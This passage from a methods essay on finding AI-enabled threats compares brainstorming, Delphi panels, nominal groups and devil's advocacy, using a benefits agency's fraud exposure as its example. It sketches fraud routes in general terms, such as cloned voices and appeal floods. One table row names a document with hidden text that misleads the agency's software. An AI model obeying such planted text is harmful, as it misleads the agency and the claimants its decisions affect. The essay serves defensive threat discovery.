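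When names are hidden, criticism seems to give people something to answer without threatening anyone in particular, which casts some doubt on Osborn's rule against criticism. Cooper, Gallupe and colleagues reported in 1998 that anonymous electronic groups produced more controversial ideas than groups whose members were named. In 2000 Postmes and Lea combined earlier experiments on anonymity in computer-supported groups and found one reliable effect, that anonymous members contributed more, especially more criticism.

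Anonymity is harder to provide among specialists than among students. If an entry about emergency advances appears on the screen, everyone knows that one of the two claims assessors wrote it. A bank detail that only the payments analyst handles gives her away completely. The organisers can weaken this link by running several sessions and pooling the entries, or by letting people add entries for a few days afterwards. Participants may also trust a promise of anonymity less when their own employer runs the software. (Delphi panels, which the next section covers, hide names in a different way.)

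### Silence at work

Specialists often work for the people who judge their ideas, while students in an experiment rarely meet their judges again. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied the untested beliefs that employees take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They began with interviews in a large corporation, used a survey to check whether the beliefs were common elsewhere, and then developed questionnaires for five of them. The answers helped predict who stayed silent at work, even after accounting for other explanations.

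In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, Edmondson describes interviews with more than 230 employees of a multinational technology company. She and Detert analysed their accounts of times when they had or had not spoken up to someone more senior. People held back suggestions for improving the work as well as bad news, even when their managers meant well. Edmondson also reports a study by Milliken and Morrison, who interviewed 40 employees in several industries. The two reasons for silence they mentioned most were fear of a negative label and of damaging relationships.

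One of the five beliefs in Leaderonomics' *Self-Censorship* is that a person needs solid data or a solution before speaking. That habit, which may be sensible in a budget meeting, would leave a threat discovery session with few or no entries, because nobody has tested the routes yet. An assessor who thinks a fraudster could probably get an advance with a borrowed identity might wait to mention it until she has checked, and the session will be over by then. Organisers can say that they want unproven entries and don't need remedies, and they can include a space on the form for "what I'm not sure about".

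This research relies mostly on people's reports of their own silence, and the beliefs predict less when someone else reports on it. Starbuck (2016), in *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, studied 1,032 employees and found only two significant results when supervisors reported how often people spoke up. Supervisors' reports are imperfect too, because supervisors can't see the ideas that employees kept from them. But the results give little support to any precise estimate of how much these beliefs harm an organisation.

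Organisers can still avoid provoking the beliefs that make people hold back. If the assessors' head of department is in the room, every weakness the assessors list is a criticism of a procedure that the head approved. Outside specialists have less to fear from the agency but may want it to hire them again.

### When the idea itself is dangerous

Assessors who don't fear judgement may still withhold a route because they think sharing it could be dangerous. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The summary *Types of information hazards* describes several of his categories. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that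 is already public.

Silence makes sense when a list of fraud routes is likely enough to leak. Suppose fraudsters would discover a route by themselves with probability q. If a specialist lists it, there is a probability p that the list leaks and fraudsters use the route before the agency can close it. Otherwise, the agency has an 80% chance of closing it in time. The chance of fraud is then p + (1 − p) × 0.2q if she lists the route and q if she doesn't, so listing it is safer as long as p is below roughly 0.8q.

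If fraudsters have a 10% chance of finding a route, she should list it as long as the risk of a leak is no more than about 8%. If they have a 0.1% chance, the limit is 0.08%. With a leak risk of 1%, she should list the first route but not the second.

So she has the most reason to withhold the routes that are hardest to think of, which are the ones the session most needs from her. Storing the list more safely reduces that reason, while urging her to be open doesn't. She can also get q wrong. A specialist may assume that her knowledge is rarer than it is, and language models could make some routes easier for outsiders to find.

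Biologists face a more serious version of this choice. Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that scientists should consider how much new information would help good and bad actors, and then disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. One of their cases is botulinum toxin H, which researchers in California reported in 2013 and believed was a new type of the toxin. They withheld its genetic sequence because they thought no antitoxin worked against it, which made it harder for other laboratories to check the claim. Later tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked. The case shows that secrecy can delay the discovery that a threat is smaller than it looked, though it can't show how often scientists keep such findings entirely to themselves.

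### Legal duties and the fear of seeming malicious

Some specialists have a duty not to share certain information. The benefits lawyer owes her clients confidentiality, and a security tester may have promised an earlier client never to discuss a flaw that the agency's system shares. National security work can bring stricter duties. In 1980 the US Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, because he had published it without the CIA review his agreement required. The government accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the book revealed nothing classified. Someone under a similar agreement can't safely rely on their own judgement of what is secret.

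Such a person can reveal information even by declining to answer. If the security tester says "I can't talk about the login system", he has told eleven people where to look, which is an attention hazard. The organisers can avoid this by asking everyone before the session to say privately which parts of the process they would rather not discuss. They can also ask employers and former clients for written permission, though the request itself may reveal something.

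People also worry that a good idea for a crime will make them look like criminals. Cropley, Kaufman and Cropley introduced the term malevolent creativity in 2008 for creativity that people deliberately use to harm others. Later studies looked at who shows it. Harris and Reiter-Palmon, for instance, linked it in 2015 to implicit aggression, a hostility that people may not report when asked. A nervous participant could wrongly take such findings as proof that her colleagues will draw conclusions about her character. An aggressive solution to an ordinary problem reveals more about a person than a fraud method she wrote because the organisers asked for one.

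Studies of malevolent creativity count the harmful ideas that people offer, so they can't show how many people had one and kept it to themselves. The closest evidence comes from the controversial topics in the brainstorming experiments above. Even when nobody mentioned evaluation, students listed about 39 ideas for aims they opposed and 54 for aims they supported. That fits a reluctance to argue for something objectionable, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the students may have known less about economic growth than about television. None of those experiments varied the danger of an idea, a legal duty to keep quiet or the risk of looking malicious, so the case for these three barriers rests on argument and individual examples.

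Organisers can measure part of the problem by asking participants about it. After their first experiment, Diehl and Stroebe asked students whether they had voiced all the ideas they had thought of, and members of talking groups admitted to suppressing more than students who had worked alone. At the end of the benefits session, each specialist could anonymously write down how many routes they had thought of and left out. Giving only a number would reveal nothing about the routes. A total of two would be reassuring, while fifteen would justify a second, more private round. This check is useful because estimates of missing routes based on repeated mentions don't account for self-censorship. If both assessors withhold the same route, it is never counted, and the list looks more complete than it is.

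### Ways of making it easier to speak

Each of the following arrangements lowers some barriers but makes it harder for participants to build on one another's ideas.

| Arrangement | Barrier it lowers most | Barrier it leaves | Cost for building on ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person submits routes privately to one organiser | Fear of colleagues' judgement | Fear of the organiser and of leaks from the full list | Participants see nothing to build on |
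| People describe a route without its details | Fear of spreading specific data | Idea and attention hazards | Readers may not know enough to add the missing step |
| Small groups whose members trust one another | Fear of leaks and of seeming malicious | Legal duties | People in different groups never combine what they know |

Small groups make it less likely that people with complementary knowledge will meet. Twelve people form 66 possible pairs, but only 12 of those pairs share a group if the organisers split people into four groups of three. If the groups are chosen at random, the benefits lawyer has an 18% chance of meeting a given machine learning engineer, compared with 45% in two groups of six. The organisers can improve these odds by choosing groups for their mix of knowledge, but people tend to trust colleagues from their own field, who are the least likely to supply the missing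 half of a route.

An idea can still help the group when its writer leaves out the dangerous details. "Some payments go out before anyone checks the claim" is enough to make a colleague think further, and it doesn't explain how to get such a payment. However, the separate team that ranks the list can't test an entry that vague, and may merge it with others that only sound similar. The writer can put the missing steps in a sealed note that one reviewer opens. In biology, the general idea can be the dangerous part, and in those cases a vague entry protects very little.

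Private submission suits the first round, since people should write alone then anyway. Connecting the entries afterwards is harder. One organiser could read everything and bring together only the people whose entries seem to fit. For the appeals fraud, she would notice that the lawyer and the engineer had each written down half of it, and ask them to talk for ten minutes. This limits how many people see each route, but one person holds the complete list, and she has to know enough about both fields to see that the two entries belong together.

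## Delphi panels and the nominal group technique

Two established procedures combine private writing with a later exchange of ideas. In the nominal group technique, people sit in one room, write silently, share their ideas in turn, discuss them and vote privately. In a Delphi panel, experts answer questionnaires anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds an organiser sends them a summary of one another's answers. According to *Demystifying the Delphi Method*, researchers developed Delphi for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the late 1950s, mainly for military forecasting.

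Both procedures normally end in a decision, so their last steps shorten the list of ideas. A threat discovery session should report every threat its participants identify, so its organisers need to know which steps add ideas and which remove them.

### Where ideas enter and where they drop out

Delbecq and Van de Ven devised the nominal group technique in 1971. *Nominal Group Technique* (Dunham, 1998) divides it into four steps: silent writing, taking turns to read out ideas while someone records them, discussion, and a private vote.

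In the Delphi panel that Boje and Murnighan (1978) describe in *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*, the organiser sends out an open question that asks for every possible solution, then a second questionnaire that summarises the replies and asks for reactions. If a clear consensus emerges, the organiser adopts it. Otherwise, the panel answers further questionnaires, each with a summary of the previous round.

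| Step | How ideas enter | How ideas drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal group technique: silent writing | Each person lists ideas alone | Someone leaves out an idea for fear of judgement |
| Nominal group technique: reading out | People add ideas that build on what they hear | Someone skips an entry, or time runs out |
| Nominal group technique: discussion | An explanation suggests another idea | The group merges two entries or talks someone out of one |
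| Nominal group technique: private vote | No new ideas | Entries with few votes disappear |
| Delphi: open first questionnaire | Each expert lists ideas alone | Someone leaves out an idea for fear of the organiser or a leak |
| Delphi: summary | No new ideas | The organiser merges entries or omits one that only one person made |
| Delphi: later questionnaires | New ideas enter only if the form has space for them | People abandon an answer that few others share, or a consensus rule removes it |

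Reading ideas out takes a long time in a large group. If the twelve specialists at the benefits agency have 60 different routes between them and need two minutes to explain each, this step takes two of their three hours. People should lose fewer ideas while waiting than they do in open conversation, because they have already written theirs down. For discovery, the organisers can leave out the vote. Burton (1987), in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, reports that even slight negativity can significantly influence it.

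The two procedures also differ in how much anonymity they give participants. In the nominal group technique only the vote is private, so everyone hears which claims assessor reads out the entry about emergency advances. Members of a Delphi panel may not even know who else is taking part, which makes such an entry harder to trace than one typed anonymously in a shared room, though the organiser can still trace it.

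### Van de Ven and Delbecq's comparison

In 1974 Van de Ven and Delbecq compared Delphi panels and the nominal group technique with ordinary discussion. *The effectiveness of Nominal, Delphi, and Interacting group decision making processes* (2014), a student's blog post about their paper, describes the design. Van de Ven and Delbecq assigned 420 people at a university in the American Midwest to 60 groups of seven, with 20 groups for each method. Every group defined the job of a part-time student counsellor in a dormitory. The Delphi groups worked by post. They counted each group's unique ideas and measured its members' satisfaction.

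| Comparison | Unique ideas | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal group technique and discussion | More with the nominal group technique, the largest gap of the three | Higher with the nominal group technique |
| Delphi and discussion | More with Delphi | No significant difference |
| Nominal group technique and Delphi | No significant difference | Higher with the nominal group technique |

The post gives the direction of these differences but not the average number of ideas, so it's unclear whether the gaps were large enough to matter in practice. It also reports that Delphi participants complained in exit interviews about the lack of social contact.

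Both procedures start with people writing alone, which may be enough to explain why they beat ordinary discussion. Van de Ven and Delbecq did not include nominal groups, so their comparison can't show whether reading ideas out or sending round a summary added anything to the writing. Their task also relied on knowledge that passes easily between people, since most students have some idea of what a dormitory counsellor does, and it included nothing like the emergency advance.

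### Why accurate forecasts say little about coverage

Much of the research on Delphi concerns its later rounds, in which people revise numerical estimates after seeing other people's. Rowe and Wright reviewed this work in 1999. Delphi groups did better than statistical groups, which average the estimates of people who never interact, in twelve studies, worse in two, and tied in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi did better than other structured procedures.

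These counts favour Delphi, but the studies differ widely. Rowe (2001) warns that researchers often test simplified laboratory versions, with different kinds of panellists and feedback, so it is unclear how far one study's results apply to another. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* notes that few studies validate the method, and these often leave out the relevant conditions.

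Boje and Murnighan's own experiment was less favourable. They asked 324 students four questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter and how many dollar bills weigh a pound. The students answered three times in groups of 3, 7 or 11. Between answers, members of Delphi groups read each other's estimates and reasons, groups using a version of the nominal group technique discussed theirs, and a third set of students reflected alone. Neither procedure was more accurate than averaging the answers of students who worked alone, and the nominal group technique was significantly less accurate than either alternative on one of the two measures. Confidence rose with each attempt in all three arrangements, so a rise in a panel's confidence does not necessarily mean its answers are more accurate.

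Even perfect forecasts would reveal little about coverage, because a panel estimates only what the organisers ask about. If the agency is exposed to 80 routes and the organisers ask about 20 of them, the panel could estimate the likelihood and cost of all 20 exactly, and coverage would still be 25%.

Estimates and ideas also need opposite treatment when one person differs from the rest. If one student guesses that Jupiter is 60,000 miles across and another guesses 110,000, their average of 85,000 is close to the true figure of 86,800, because the errors partly cancel. An estimate far from all the others is often wrong, so moving it towards the group tends to help. But a harm route that only one person lists may be one that only she could know about, and it can be lost if she is moved towards the group's view.

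McKiernan (2007), in *Delphi technique*, recommends expert opinion, gathered through methods such as Delphi, for structural changes like technological upheavals. He argues that people cannot predict unknowable events and can only imagine them with scenario methods. Threat discovery is closer to imagining unknowable events than most Delphi studies are.

### Two AI panels that started from a finished list

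Recent Delphi studies of AI risk have mostly used the method to make estimates, and two of them report where their lists came from. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts judged how severe the harm could be over five years, who is vulnerable and who is responsible for addressing it. The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Saeri and colleagues chose the repository's taxonomy partly because its designers intended it to cover every risk without overlap.

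The published methods describe no step at which an expert could add a 25th risk. Experts could write comments for the others to read in later rounds, and one used a comment to ask for another type of affected person, such as someone refused a loan because of a biased system. The published analysis has seven types of actor, and the "affected stakeholder" type arguably covers that person. A comment could therefore introduce a new idea, but the study gives no rule for turning a comment into an item that everyone rates.

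Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their 24 categories may omit some outcomes and hide differences within a category. The whole benefits session would fall under one category, "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". The agency could have a precise rating of that category and still not know whether anyone could exploit its emergency advances.

An item that makes the list may still be left out of the main results. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but the severity scale covered only harms such as deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy. Experts said they found this risk hard to rate, and Saeri and colleagues left it out of the main figures. They warn against taking its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant.

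In December 2025 Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, fixed nine attack scenarios before their Delphi began. They combined types of attacker, target and method. Five levels of attacker and four groups of targets already make 20 pairs before anyone picks a method. They then used four principles to choose among the combinations:

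- They favoured attacks that had been common in the past.
- They removed attacks that seemed unrealistic, such as hobby hackers attacking critical infrastructure.
- They kept only attacks where they expected AI to help noticeably.
- They removed scenarios that closely resembled others.

Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list. Crossing categories like this can reveal combinations that nobody would have suggested, so it is a useful discovery method in itself. But favouring attacks that were common in the past makes it harder to find new ones, and the realism test depends on someone correctly judging what AI makes possible. Murray and colleagues partly allowed for this by pairing scenarios with small and large targets to see whether AI lets attackers reach better-defended ones.

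Nine of the 43 experts whom the researchers approached then gave two rounds of estimates for only one scenario, an attack on a small company with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 estimates per round. Between rounds, the experts discussed their reasons in an online workshop. When Murray and colleagues calculated the total risk, they based each simulated result on a single expert's estimates, so experts with unusual views still influenced the total. However, the procedure had no step for proposing a tenth scenario.

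This process takes weeks or months, so Murray and colleagues also tried having a language model play five different experts. The simulated experts varied less than the human ones did. This could reflect genuine agreement, but it could also mean that the five were not very different. Low variation might be harmless for estimates, but it would be a serious drawback in an open first round, because five experts who think alike would list much the same routes.

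Neither project set out to discover threats, so fixing the list first made sense. It becomes a problem if a developer cites ratings like these as evidence that it has identified its risks, because the experts only rated risks that others had already identified.

### How a consensus rule deletes what one expert knows

An open first round doesn't protect unusual ideas if a later step removes them. In the earlier example, 40 of the specialists' 60 routes came from one person each and ten came from two people each. If the organisers keep only routes that at least two people named, 20 remain. If they require at least three people, a quarter of the panel, ten remain.

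Such a rule is most likely to remove routes that only experts would list. If two of the twelve panelists are claims assessors and only they would list the emergency advance, it can get at most two mentions, or 17%. Any threshold above 17% removes the route even if both assessors list it.

Rating instead of counting can have the same effect. Saeri and colleagues counted a vulnerability or responsibility rating as consensus when at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell on it (a supplement to the paper puts the second figure at 50%). They used this rule to report agreement, not to remove risks. Suppose the agency uses it to decide which routes to keep, and the specialists rate each route from 1 to 5. Ten people who know nothing about advances rate the route 2, and the two assessors rate it 5. The median is 2, and only 83% of the ratings are within one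 point of it, so the panel has not reached consensus.

The assessors then see a chart showing that they are outnumbered ten to two. If both lower their rating to 3 in the next round, every rating is within one point of the median and 83% are exactly on it. The panel has reached consensus that the route is minor, although nobody has learned anything new about it. Saeri and colleagues reduced this danger by asking experts to rate only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

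Real panels can also be too divided for a threshold to work. Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose up to three of the 24 risks that worried them most. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular answer. A rule that kept only the risks chosen by at least half of the experts would have eliminated all 24.

A summary can drop a route even when no rule requires it. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, notes that the facilitator is responsible for passing on important information, since the experts never meet. Suppose a lawyer at the agency writes, "Flood the agency with appeals, because payments continue until it decides them", and an engineer writes, "Flood the helpline with AI calls". The facilitator might combine the two as "overwhelm staff with automated requests". The panel would then never see that payments continue during an appeal,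 which is how the fraudster makes money.

Saeri and colleagues used a safer arrangement, showing the experts an AI-generated summary with the original comments underneath. In one example, the summary condensed 12 comments about AI systems pursuing their own goals and included several views attributed to a single expert. Experts can easily check a summary against 12 comments, but few would read several hundred, so a view missing from the summary would go almost as unnoticed as if the organiser had deleted it.

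### A Delphi panel for discovery

Organisers could keep Delphi's open first round and drop the steps that remove ideas. Several existing versions do part of this. Sandford's *The Delphi Technique* describes the policy Delphi, which looks for the strongest opposing views on an issue instead of consensus. In an earlier pilot for the cyber-risk project, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had experts discuss their estimates to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, then combined the estimates mathematically. Resource papers in action research, a website on research methods, describes a face-to-face Delphi that begins with individual work on a question with few constraints, to make the most of what each person alone knows, although it still aims for consensus. These examples show that organisers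 can run a panel this way, but they don't measure its effect on coverage.

For the benefits agency, the first round would ask each specialist privately, "How could somebody use AI to defraud this agency?", without giving any sample routes. This is the best-tested part of the design because it amounts to a nominal group, though researchers have tested nominal groups mostly on students.

The organiser then removes the names and merges two entries only if every step matches. She forwards entries that only one person named in that person's own words, and doesn't show how many people named each route, because a large number next to a familiar entry could make the others look unimportant. These rules are inferences from the arithmetic of thresholds, and they also preserve mistakes, which cost money to check. On the earlier figures, checking all 40 entries that only one person named would cost €12,000,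 which pays for itself if there is more than a 0.6% chance that they include a real route the agency would otherwise miss.

In the second round, each specialist reads some of the entries as prompts and writes new routes alone, without rating anything. The evidence for this step is mixed because other people's ideas can also narrow a search, so each specialist gets a different selection. With 60 entries and twelve specialists, assigning ten entries each means that two people read every entry and only the organiser sees more than a sixth of a dangerous list.

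The organiser has to choose the readers carefully. Suppose an engineer wrote, "Look for any payment that goes out before the checks", and two of the other eleven specialists are claims assessors. If the organiser picks two readers at random from the eleven, the chance that at least one is an assessor is 1 − (9/11 × 8/10), or 35%. She can guarantee one by sending every entry about payments to an assessor, then pick the other reader at random in case someone from another field sees an unexpected use for the idea.

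A third round can fill in missing steps and collect any routes that the second round prompted. Skulmoski (2007) writes that a Delphi study may stop when the panel reaches consensus, when new answers stop adding anything, or when the panel has exchanged enough information. The estimate from repeated mentions works only for the first round, so in later rounds the organiser can use the cost of each new route to decide whether to continue. If an hour produces five new routes, each costs €240 at the earlier rate of €1,200 an hour, which is less than the €500 that seemed worth paying. At two new routes an hour, each costs €600, and the money might be better spent on bringing in somebody with different knowledge.

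Participants may also drop out between rounds. In Saeri and colleagues' study, 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three rounds. If each of the two assessors independently had a 21% chance of dropping out, the chance of losing at least one would be 38%. That assessor's routes would stay on the list, but perhaps without the steps that make them testable. The organiser should therefore ask for those steps as soon as the first round closes, while both assessors are still likely to reply.

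## Devil's advocates and genuine dissent

A Delphi panel protects a lone view by keeping people apart. Other methods have people argue, so that the group doesn't settle on an untested view. In devil's advocacy, the organiser appoints someone to argue against the group's view, whatever that person believes. In dialectical inquiry, part of the group writes down the assumptions behind a plan and builds a rival plan on the opposite assumptions. The whole group then debates both plans and decides which assumptions to keep.

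Suppose the twelve specialists at the benefits agency agree that emergency advances are safe because each payment is small. A devil's advocate would attack that reasoning, perhaps by asking whether anyone counts repeat applications. In dialectical inquiry, the group would first list the view's assumptions, for example that a fraudster applies by hand for one advance at a time. It would then reverse them to imagine a fraudster who uses AI to file thousands of applications, and someone would have to work out how that fraud would run.

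Richard Cosier notes that only dialectical inquiry requires a specific alternative, and suggests that groups may get the benefit without one. That may be true when a company is choosing a strategy, but in a threat discovery session the alternative is itself a new harm route.

### Better decisions, not longer lists

In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with a consensus procedure in groups of MBA students working on a business case. Groups that used either method produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. The consensus groups were happier with their work and more willing to keep working together.

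Later comparisons disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions this time, but those groups took longer to finish their plans. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), students and experienced managers played a business game, and dialectical inquiry led to the best long-term position and the most satisfied participants. In *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, Schweiger and Finger (1984) point out that much of the early research used a laboratory task in which people learn to predict an outcome from several cues, which has little in common with planning.

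Researchers agree more widely that either method is better than no challenge. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise earlier research as showing that both improve on simply following an expert's advice. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis supports this most clearly for devil's advocacy.

These studies mostly measure the quality of a decision or of the assumptions behind it. A group that considers three strategies, attacks each one and picks the best can score well without thinking of a fourth. Likewise, a devil's advocate might help the specialists decide correctly that cloned voices are a bigger danger than forged tenancy agreements without adding to the threats the session covers.

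### Sincere dissenters and appointed ones

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether it matters that a devil's advocate is only playing a part. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one experiment, in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant believed she was exchanging arguments with other people, but the researchers had written the arguments in advance. Two of the supposed others agreed with her that the award should be low. In some versions a third argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases.

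After hearing the devil's advocate, people mainly thought of more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion was unknown. The sincere dissenter had a better effect than any of the three.

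In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people think more when someone sincerely disagrees with them, and that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. A specialist's sincere opinion is also evidence. Suppose a route has a 10% chance of being real, and a claims assessor says "this would work" about 80% of real routes and 20% of false ones. If she says it sincerely, the chance that the route is real rises to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. If the organiser told her to say it, the chance stays at 10% unless the reasons she gives change it.

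A devil's advocate had less effect than a sincere dissenter, even when the others knew she agreed with her assigned position. An organiser who asks a sceptical assessor to "play devil's advocate" may therefore weaken a real objection by presenting it as a role. But the experiment compared the role with dissent that somebody had already voiced. If the assessor would otherwise stay silent because her manager is listening, the role is still useful because it gives her an excuse to object.

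### Groups told to criticise each other

Osborn's rules ban criticism while a group is listing ideas. In 2004, Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues tested the opposite instruction in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*. They gave 52 groups in California and 39 in Paris twenty minutes to suggest ways of reducing traffic congestion. Each group had five students, one of whom only wrote down the others' ideas.

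The researchers gave some groups only the task. They also told the rest that the best way to find good solutions is to produce many, and asked them to say whatever came to mind. Half of these groups were told not to criticise, and the other half to debate and even criticise each other's ideas. Afterwards, everyone except the note-taker privately wrote down any new ideas and any they had kept to themselves.

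| Average | Task only | Many ideas, no criticism | Many ideas, with criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group, United States | 19.8 | 23.7 | 24.8 |
| Ideas per group, France | 15.5 | 18.3 | 21.0 |
| Ideas per group, both countries | 17.9 | 21.2 | 23.1 |
| "Total production" per person, both countries | 5.8 | 6.9 | 7.4 |

Groups told to criticise listed significantly more ideas than groups that heard only the task. However, the groups told to criticise were also encouraged to produce many ideas, which could alone explain the gain. The fairer comparison is between groups told to criticise and groups told not to, and their difference in ideas per group was not significant in either country or in both combined.

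Criticism had a significant advantage over Osborn's rule only on "total production", which adds a quarter of the group's ideas to the ones each person wrote down afterwards. The analysis therefore includes each group's count four times, once per speaking member, as if these were separate results. This makes the advantage look more certain than it is.

Nemeth and colleagues do not report how much the groups criticised each other, or how good or rare their ideas were. They suggest that permission to criticise may free people from worrying about judgement. But in the American groups, people told to criticise remembered more ideas they had thought of but not voiced than people given only the task, which fits poorly with that explanation. The experiment is good evidence that inviting criticism doesn't ruin a brainstorm among students, but weak evidence that it improves one.

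In Diehl and Stroebe's experiments, by contrast, expecting judges cut the output of people working alone by almost half. Participants could not reply to those judges, who were strangers, whereas the students discussing traffic could argue with their peers. Curhan, Labuzova and Mehta found in *Cooperative Criticism* that the effect of criticism also depends on whether a group is cooperative or competitive. They ran 100 brainstorming sessions with people who had a stake in a controversial expansion planned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Criticism can improve brainstorming and creativity, study suggests*, cooperative groups encouraged to criticise produced 16% more ideas, which observers rated 17% more creative. In competitive groups, the same encouragement led to 16% fewer ideas, rated 23% less creative.

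The specialists share a goal, but their session may not feel cooperative to the claims assessors when a security tester calls their procedure careless, especially if their employer reads the list. An organiser can reduce this risk by having people criticise the claim that a safeguard works rather than the work of whoever runs it.

Osborn wanted groups to postpone criticism until they had a list of ideas. Berkun's *In Defense of Brainstorming* quotes him describing such a list as a pool to screen and develop later. The experiments on criticism during a session do not show what criticism adds once the list exists.

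### Objections from a language model

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) tested criticism at that later point. In its experiment, 45 design students each worked alone to improve a website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, some students reviewed their own work. Others read prompts about how the interests of residents and city staff might conflict. The rest received objections from an AI agent that spoke for people the design might harm. Everyone then revised their draft.

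| Average per student in the second draft | Reviewed alone | Written prompts about conflict | Objections from the AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ideas | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Edits to existing ideas | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |

Students who considered conflict, through either written prompts or an AI agent's objections, improved more of their existing ideas than students who reviewed alone. However, those who read the written prompts added significantly fewer new ideas than those who reviewed alone. One explained that asking whether people would approve of her new ideas "brought all those ideas down". Students who faced the AI agent's objections fell in between, and the number of new ideas they added did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. Five students who considered conflict deleted ideas, while nobody who reviewed alone did. Deletion can improve a website by removing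 a weak feature, but in threat discovery it means that nobody checks the deleted harm route.

Most experiments with AI dissenters measure group decisions. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three strangers choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. As in Stasser and Titus's hidden profiles, each member held facts that the others lacked. In two-thirds of the groups, a language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for another candidate when the group seemed to agree too quickly. The model was not told which candidate was best. With the model, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it.

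The experiment can't show how much of this came from the devil's advocacy, because the model did all three jobs. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay et al., 2025), an earlier experiment with 281 groups, found that a language model acting as facilitator got people to share more information but did not significantly improve their decisions. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so devil's advocacy is only one possible reason their results differed.

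For threat discovery, the facts that groups failed to mention matter more than the candidate they chose. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, the members of each group held a total of six private facts about the best candidate. Groups without the model mentioned 1.7 of these on average, and groups where the model addressed everyone mentioned 2.3, which is still less than half. Groups with the model also sent more messages expressing agreement, which suits a hiring decision but gives a threat discovery session no additional routes.

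Senior people may give little weight to a model's objections. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and gave the junior reasons to prefer a different option. In some discussions, a model posted its own counterarguments. In others, it also reworded the junior's private objections and posted them as its own.

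Juniors were more satisfied with the outcome when the model argued independently, by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. When it passed on their objections, their sense of safety fell by 1.4 points, although this was meant to protect them. They watched the others dismiss their views as a machine's. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The participants were role-playing their ranks, but real managers have at least as much reason to ignore a machine. An organiser who wants to hide who raised an objection would do better to post it as coming from an anonymous colleague.

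### Challenging a claim that the list is complete

Dissent is of little use during the first round of writing, because there is no shared view to oppose. It may also make people test each idea before they write it down, as the written prompts seem to have done to the design students. Once the specialists have written their lists, one claim worth challenging is that the list is nearly complete, which people tend to believe too readily.

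Dialectical inquiry works better than a devil's advocate for challenging a claim that the list of threats is complete, because an advocate who says "there must be more" gives the group nothing to work on. In dialectical inquiry, the group writes down the assumptions its entries share and reverses each one, and then each person writes new threat routes alone.

| What most entries assume | The reverse | A route this could suggest |
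|---|---|---|
| The fraudster is a claimant | The fraudster is a landlord | A landlord uses AI to write letters from tenants who have moved out |
| The fraudster wants a payment | The fraudster wants to stop one | Cloned voices report genuine claimants as cheats, and the agency suspends their payments |
| A person reads the evidence | Software reads it | A document contains hidden text that misleads the agency's software |

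The experiments on dialectical inquiry did not count new ideas, so its value for threat discovery is inferred. The method also can't reverse an assumption that nobody notices. Someone who didn't write the entries could list the assumptions, since the writers may find them too obvious to mention.

### Challenging a claim that a route is impossible

The other claim worth challenging is that a particular route could not work, as when the former helpline manager rejects the cloned voices. If the others defer to her experience, the group drops the route.

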